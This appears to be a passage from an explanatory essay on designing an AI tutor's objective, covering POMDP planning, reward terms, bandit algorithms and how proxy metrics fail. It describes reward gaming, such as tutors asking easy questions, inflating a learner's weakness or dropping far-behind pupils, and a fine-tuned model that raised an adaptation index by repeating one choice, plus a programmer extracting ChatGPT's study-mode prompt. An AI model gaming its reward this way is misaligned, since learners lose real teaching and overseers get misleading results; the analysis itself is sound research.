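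If acceleration's supporters are right about pupils who are far behind, the grade-level version should match or beat the others on both tests, even among pupils four or more grades behind. If it does better only among pupils with small gaps, the two sides have mostly been describing different pupils.

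## How to specify the tutor's objective

Anyone who programs or trains a tutor for the grade 8 girl has to decide what counts as success. In 1972 the psychologist Richard Atkinson listed what a theory of instruction needs: a model of how learning happens, a list of things the teacher can do, a statement of what the learner should end up knowing, and a scale for weighing the cost of each activity against its results. A language model can already do most of what a teacher might do in conversation, but its developers still have to supply the model of learning, the learning goal, and the scale.

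### Planning for a learner whose level is hidden

Atkinson's list corresponds closely to a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), a model for planning a series of actions when the planner can't see the true state of the world. For a tutor, the parts of this model are as follows.

| Part | What it means in tutoring |
|---|---|
| Hidden state, s | The learner's profile: which skills she has, and how securely |
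| Action, a | Whatever the tutor does next, such as explaining, setting a problem, retesting or stopping |
| Observation, o | What the tutor sees in response, such as an answer, some working or "idk" |
| P(o \| s, a) | How likely that response is from a learner with that profile, allowing for slips and guesses |
| T(s′ \| s, a) | How likely the action is to change her profile from s to s′, through learning or forgetting |
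| Reward, R | What the tutor is trying to achieve |

Because the tutor can't see the profile, it keeps a probability b(s) for every profile the learner might have. After each response it updates them:

new b(s′) = Σ b(s) × P(o | s, a) × T(s′ | s, a) / Σ b(s) × P(o | s, a)

where both sums run over all profiles s. Bayesian knowledge tracing is the smallest useful case, with one skill that the learner either has or lacks and never forgets.

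Most of a tutor's actions both teach and test. A fractions problem, for example, gives a student practice and shows the tutor some of what she knows. The tutor doesn't need a separate reward for asking diagnostic questions, because a good plan will include them whenever the answers would change the lesson.

Suppose the girl is equally likely to be at 300 or 460 on the scale from the triangle model, in which a perfectly placed learner gains 66 points a year. If the tutor teaches at 460 all year, she gains either 66 points or 2, an average of 34. Teaching at 380, halfway between, also gives 34. If the tutor spends 1% of the year on a test that reveals her level, she gains about 65. Even a test that picks the wrong level one time in ten would give her an average gain of 59. A perfect test of this length is worth giving if there is more than about a 1% chance that a learner who seems to be at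 460 is really at 300.

A tutor that looks only one exchange ahead would miss this benefit, because the test teaches the girl little by itself and its value comes from the lessons that follow.

*Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning* (Rafferty, Brunskill and colleagues, 2016) tested this kind of planning on people learning artificial concepts. In one task, the learner had to work out a hidden rule for a set of numbers, such as multiples of seven, from examples. People learned faster with planning than with simpler ways of choosing what to show. The researchers planned with three models of how people learn, and none gave the best results on every task. The quality of a plan depends on the accuracy of its model of the learner, and school mathematics is much harder to model than a number game.

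If a learner either has or lacks each of a hundred skills, there are about 10^30 possible profiles. Prerequisites rule out many of them, but a tutor still has to approximate, for instance by tracking a limited set of plausible profiles, as Chung and colleagues did in Taipei.

### The reward, term by term

For one learner, a reasonable reward is

R = Σ wₖ × (later score in area k − starting score in area k) − c × hours

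where the areas might be number, algebra and reading, wₖ is how much a point in each area is worth, and c is the cost of an hour of the learner's time. The tutor should choose the plan with the highest expected R.

The scores need a vertical scale, one that spans grades, or progress from a grade 4 to a grade 6 level will hardly count. Points on that scale are safer than "months of schooling", which depend on how fast other pupils learn. Chung and colleagues convert their gain of 0.15 SD into six to nine months by assuming that students normally gain 0.20 to 0.30 SD a year. At the lowest benchmark they cite, 0.15 SD a year, the same gain would equal a full year. Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

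Someone other than the tutor should set the starting test. Otherwise the tutor could raise its reward by making the learner look weaker than she is.

The later score should come from a test weeks or months after the lessons, so that it measures what students retain. In Atkinson's model of learning German vocabulary, a word could be unlearned, temporarily learned or permanently learned, and a student would answer correctly in either of the last two states. He therefore counted only the words that students would still know on a delayed test. Students must also take the test without help, since they can do well with a chatbot and badly without one.

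The time penalty, c, stops the tutor from pursuing tiny gains forever. One way to set it is to ask what the learner would otherwise be doing. If a school year includes 150 hours of mathematics, a well-placed pupil in the triangle model gains 0.44 points an hour. A girl at 300 whose class is working at 460 gains about 0.01 points an hour, so she loses almost no mathematics by missing an hour of that class, but if she misses art or football, she loses something the scale doesn't measure.

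As a rough example, students in Chung and colleagues' trial who got the algorithm's problems spent about half an hour longer on each of ten modules, or five extra hours in all, and gained 0.15 SD. If the extra time produced the whole gain, each extra hour added 0.03 SD, which would probably justify the time even if c were fairly high.

The reward also has to count learners who leave. A tutor scored only on those who take the final test could raise its average by driving away the weakest learners. *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities*, by Bassen and colleagues, evaluates an algorithm for assigning online course material by learning gains, number of assignments and dropout, and reports that it compared well with two simpler strategies. According to *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning*, that algorithm's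 reward was based on the difference between test scores before and after the course.

### Following the learner's progress

A tutor can also choose tasks by tracking where the learner is improving, without a full model of her. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Clément, Roy and colleagues, 2013) presents two algorithms that do this. An expert lists the skills and exercises and, if necessary, some rough limits on their order. The algorithms estimate the learner's progress on each exercise and favour the exercises where she is progressing most. The researchers built this method into a tablet application that taught children to break up numbers by paying with money, and tested it with 400 children aged 7 and 8 in 11 schools.

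In its simplest form, the measure is

progress = success rate on recent attempts − success rate on earlier attempts

The tutor should favor exercises on which a student's success rate is rising. If her success on comparing fractions has risen from 40% to 70%, for example, the tutor should give her more of those exercises. Exercises she always gets right or always gets wrong show no progress. So if she always gets linear equations wrong, the tutor will move away from them without anyone having to work out that she is at grade 4 level.

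However, the measure is noisy. With four recent attempts and four earlier ones, the difference has a standard error of about 35 percentage points when the learner gets half of them right, so the tutor needs many attempts or must pool evidence across similar exercises. The measure also doesn't tell the tutor which level to start at, and improvement within a session may not last. *Hierarchical Multi-Armed Bandits for the Concurrent Intelligent Tutoring of Concepts and Problems* (2024) describes later versions that address the last two problems, one by searching more efficiently for the learner's starting zone and another by adding a model of forgetting.

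### The mixed record of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning methods find good actions by pursuing a reward. Researchers have used them to order lessons since the 1960s, with uneven results. In 21 of 36 studies published by 2019, at least one learned policy clearly beat every alternative tested.

Results depended heavily on what the algorithm was sequencing. For vocabulary and similar material, where learning one item hardly affects another, 11 of 14 studies found a clear benefit. Where topics depended on one another, as they do in school mathematics, no study found a policy that clearly beat all the alternatives. Only 3 of 15 classroom studies found a benefit overall, though 4 more found one for weaker students.

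The studies also often compared the algorithms with poor alternatives. Of 24 studies that found a benefit, either overall or for weaker students, 17 compared the algorithm only with random ordering or with other learned policies that had no record of working well. Those comparisons don't show that the algorithm would beat an experienced teacher's sequence.

Psychologists have good models of how people remember and forget vocabulary, but nobody has an equally good model of how a gap in fractions affects a student's algebra. Most of the vocabulary studies also taught material new to every learner, so they were more alike. Chung and colleagues' later success fits this pattern fairly well, since their algorithm chose among only four difficulty levels and helped beginners most.

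A sensible design for the grade 8 girl would let a prerequisite map decide which skills she is ready for and use the algorithm only to choose among them. Developers should also simulate the algorithm with several different models of learners before giving it to pupils, because several policies that looked good under one model did no better than the alternative with real students. But one policy passed such a check and still showed no benefit, partly because the new students differed from those whose data the researchers had used.

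### How proxies go wrong

A delayed test may come months after the lesson, so developers want something they can measure sooner. The usual substitutes tend to rise when pupils learn, but a tutor can also raise them without teaching anything.

Pupil satisfaction is the easiest measure to collect, but a lesson can please a pupil without teaching her much. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* describes a plan to train ChatGPT's tutoring behaviour into the company's main models after finding out what works "through iteration and student feedback". This could work well if the feedback includes later test results. If the feedback is mostly ratings, the plan has the same weakness as any other preference training.

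Engagement has a similar problem, because a tutor can keep pupils busy with streaks, jokes and easy wins. In 2014, Mandel and colleagues used reinforcement learning to maximise the number of levels that players completed in an educational game. The players completed more levels, but this is weak evidence of what they learned.

Time on the platform is worse because it rewards slow teaching. If one tutor teaches a skill in 10 hours and another takes 20, the slower tutor scores higher. Rewarding tutors for using less time doesn't solve the problem, because a tutor can save time by choosing quick activities that teach little. Beck, Woolf and Beal (2000) successfully trained a tutor to minimise the time students spent on each problem, but that objective has this weakness.

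Rewarding a tutor for correct answers during the session gives it an incentive to ask easy questions. *PedagoReLearn* (Hallmark, 2026) shows a subtler effect in a simulation. The tutor lost one point for every step and gained one for each correct quiz answer, so a successful quiz had a net score of zero while teaching or reviewing lost a point. The trained tutor used quizzes slightly more often than a fixed rotation did, for 36 to 39% of its actions compared with 33%. Its learners also reached mastery faster, in about 26 steps instead of 37. But the simulated learners never forgot anything, so the tutor had no reason to review. Real learners do forget, so the same reward would undervalue review.

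### A metric for adaptation that made teaching worse

Measuring adaptation directly might avoid these problems. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) tried this in *The learner who does not learn*. They had a leading language model plan five activities for each of 2,000 invented learners. For each activity, the model made five choices, such as how much guidance to give and how complex the content should be. An index scored each choice from −1 to +1 by how well it suited the learner's knowledge, stage and circumstances, then averaged the scores.

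The researchers fine-tuned an open model to correct the lowest-scoring plans, and their average index rose from 0.05 to 0.42. But when 31 trained educators rated the plans without knowing which had been corrected, the corrected plans' average rating fell from 4.46 to 3.03. Ratings of unmodified plans stayed the same, and a further check ruled out the switch to a different model as the cause.

The index scored each activity as if the learner had not changed. If close guidance suits a beginner, it gets the top score in both the first and fifth activities, although she should need less of it by the fifth. Because the index averaged these separate scores, a tutor could maximize it by repeating the single best choice, and the fine-tuned model did this in every case. In a POMDP, the learner's state changes after each activity, so the best action changes too.

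The educators' ratings don't measure learning either, and the study covers written plans rather than conversations with pupils. Even so, the study is a clear warning about using a good measure as a training target. Before training on any proxy, developers should check that tutors which raise it also raise scores on the delayed test, because a correlation among pupils who all use the same tutor doesn't establish this.

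### Three years below the pass mark

Grade-level exams can fail to show almost everything a tutor achieves with a learner who is far behind, as may have happened in the Mindspark trials. They still seem a better target because pupils take them unaided and the results matter to them. For example, suppose a girl starts at 300 on the triangle model's scale, where learning falls to zero 165 points from the centre of the lesson. One tutor teaches her at 460 for three years, while another teaches at her current level and moves up as she does.

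| End of year | Taught at 460 | Taught at her current level | Passes at 460? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | 366 | Neither |
| 2 | 305 | 432 | Neither |
| 3 | 309 | 498 | Only when taught at her level |

After two years, she is 127 points higher with the second tutor than with the first, a difference of more than one standard deviation on this scale. A school that looked only at passes would see no difference between the tutors until the end of the third year.

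The example favours the exam as an objective by keeping the pass mark at 460. If the pass mark rose by 60 points a year, to 520 and then 580, the girl would fail all three exams even with the second tutor, although her shortfall would shrink from 94 points to 88 and then 82. The example also assumes perfect placement and a full 66-point gain every year, which few real programmes could deliver.

Rewarding the tutor for passes within the year would lead it to give up on learners who are far behind. A learner can gain at most 66 points in a year, so only those who start at 394 or above can reach the pass mark of 460. Lessons can't change the reward for anyone lower, so if the objective penalizes teaching time at all, the tutor's best plan is to stop teaching them. It would then spend its effort on pupils just below the pass mark. Using a longer horizon or rewarding points gained on a vertical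 scale removes this incentive.

### Choices that data cannot settle

The reward can still reasonably include exam results, because a pass may lead to a course or a job. How much weight to give them is a judgement about the learner's life. Suppose the girl has time before an exam either to learn fractions, which would raise her scale score by 10 points, or to memorise standard equations, which would add nothing to her scale score but raise her chance of passing from 5% to 25%. Memorising is the better choice only if a pass is worth more than 50 points, or about nine months of well-placed teaching. A family can discuss that trade-off more easily than an abstract weight.

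When a tutor serves many learners, someone also has to decide how to combine their gains. In the Sierra Leone trial of Gemini, the fitted line put the gain at 0.445 SD for a pupil who started 1 SD above average and 0.055 SD for one who started 1 SD below. A hypothetical tutor that raised both by 0.20 SD would have a lower average gain (0.20 SD against 0.25 SD) but would do far more for the weaker pupil. It would be the better tutor if a gain for the weaker pupil counts at least 1.7 times as much as the same gain for the stronger one. Trial results cannot determine whether it should count that much. Developers should avoid rewarding a tutor for narrowing the gap, since it could do so by holding strong pupils back.

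The learner, her parents and her school may also want different things. The girl may want to finish tonight's homework, her parents may want her to pass in June, and her school may want the class to stay together. Each has a reasonable claim, because she has to do the work and live with the result, her parents are responsible for her, and the school knows what the next course requires. But the school may also care about its pass rate, and a tired 13-year-old is not the best judge of what she will need in two years.

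Technology companies tend to leave the choice of objective to institutions. OpenAI (2026) recommends that schoolchildren get AI support through "teacher-guided experiences". OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) argues that there is no single right thing to optimise and that education systems and teachers should guide the trade-offs. Outside school, the learner often decides by default. When ChatGPT's study mode launched in 2025, students could switch it off at any time, and BGR's *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating* reports that parents could not lock it on.

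Some evidence supports giving learners some choice over what they study. In Atkinson's experiment with German vocabulary, students who chose their own words did 53% better than those who got words at random, while students whose words an algorithm chose did 108% better. The students who chose for themselves evidently knew something useful about what they needed. The school and family could agree on the goal and the date for reaching it, tests could determine the starting level, and the learner could choose among tasks that would help her about equally.

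### Safeguards

A tutor will sometimes get a learner's level wrong, so it needs ways to find out. Its initial estimate should be uncertain enough for test results to correct it quickly. If the tutor starts from grade 8 with a standard deviation of one grade, and a test with the same standard deviation correctly places a pupil at grade 4, the combined estimate is grade 6, still two grades too high. With an initial standard deviation of 2.5 grades, the same test result would bring the estimate to about grade 4.6. The narrower estimate would need about seven such tests to get as close. Where a school has data on its pupils, the estimate should also start from their typical level.

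Regular retesting limits the harm from any remaining placement errors. In the triangle model, a learner placed 80 points from her true level gains 34 points in a year instead of 66. If an unaided test every two months catches the error, the shortfall is only about 5 points. Retests should include skills the tutor has already marked as learned, because the learner may have forgotten some. If she makes no progress after several different explanations, the tutor should alert a teacher instead of repeating the same exercise.

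A learner who moves down also needs a route back to grade-level work. The Aurora Institute, an American education non-profit, describes a New Classrooms method called anchoring, in which the pupil keeps the grade-level standard as her target and goes back only to the earlier skills it requires. This takes longer than teaching the standard alone. Chung and colleagues used a simpler rule in their course, requiring every student to complete at least two medium, two hard and two very hard problems in each module, whatever the algorithm recommended. A fixed quota of grade 8 problems could discourage a pupil four years behind, but one every few weeks would give her a chance to show if the tutor has placed her too low.

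Finally, the girl, her parents and her teacher should be able to see her level in each skill, the evidence for it, how uncertain the estimate is and when the next test will be. They should also be able to challenge the placement, ideally by asking for another test. The tutor can describe her level kindly. "You can already multiply, and fractions are the next thing you need for equations" is accurate and more useful to her than "You are at grade 4 level."

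### What published specifications ask for

The wording in Google's early work on LearnLM comes closest to this objective. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024) lists five principles for a tutor: encourage active learning, manage cognitive load, deepen metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), stimulate curiosity, and adapt to the learner's goals and needs. Adapting means assessing where the learner is and where she wants to be, then planning how to bridge the gap. But a reply can satisfy the other four principles at the wrong level, as a lively, well-organised discussion of linear equations would for the grade 8 girl.

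*LearnLM* later moved the choice of teaching method into the instructions that a developer writes for each product. A developer could therefore ask for a diagnostic test, regular retests and a route back to grade-level work, or could write only "teach grade 8 mathematics". Experts rated a system called Learn Your Way using the rubric in *Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* (2025). The rubric's motivation criteria include a level of challenge between too easy and too hard, while its personalisation criteria cover whether the material fits the user's interests, preferences and characteristics. An expert can judge the level of challenge only by knowing what the particular learner can do.

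OpenAI's study mode began as a set of instructions to ChatGPT. The programmer Simon Willison got the model to reveal them and published an extract (Willison, 2025). It tells ChatGPT to ask about the user's goals or grade level if it doesn't know them, to "keep this lightweight", and to aim its explanations at a 10th grade student if the user doesn't answer. If the grade 8 girl gave her enrolled grade, the lesson would be four grades too high, or six if she didn't answer. The instructions also tell ChatGPT to build on what the user knows and to check, after a hard part, that the user can restate or use the idea. These checks might reveal the problem, but the extract contains no diagnostic test. At launch, OpenAI was still exploring how to track progress across conversations and match each student's skill level more closely, and the instructions may have changed since.

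SHAPE gives the most exact specification. Zhao and colleagues define a "teaching frontier" as the concepts that a question requires and the student lacks, but whose immediate prerequisites she has mastered. When the student has gaps, a good reply must teach at least one concept on the frontier, teach nothing she already knows, and stay within what the question requires. If the girl asks about 2x/3 = 8, the tutor would teach the fractions she needs to solve the equation, much as it would with anchoring. But the definition assumes that her profile is already known, and it judges only the form of each reply, not what she later remembers or how long the lesson takes.

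OpenAI's newer work focuses more on results. In a randomised trial with more than 300 college students, those with access to study mode scored about 15% higher on a microeconomics exam than those who used ordinary online resources. On a neuroscience exam, the difference was indistinguishable from zero, and technical problems had reduced some students' study time. Students studied for only about 40 minutes before each exam, so the trial provides little evidence of lasting gains. OpenAI has since developed measures that track the same learner's persistence, motivation and recall over time, as well as exam scores where schools provide them. Researchers are studying these measures with nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 in Estonia. The measures could supply the later score in the reward if some of the tests are unaided and use a vertical scale.
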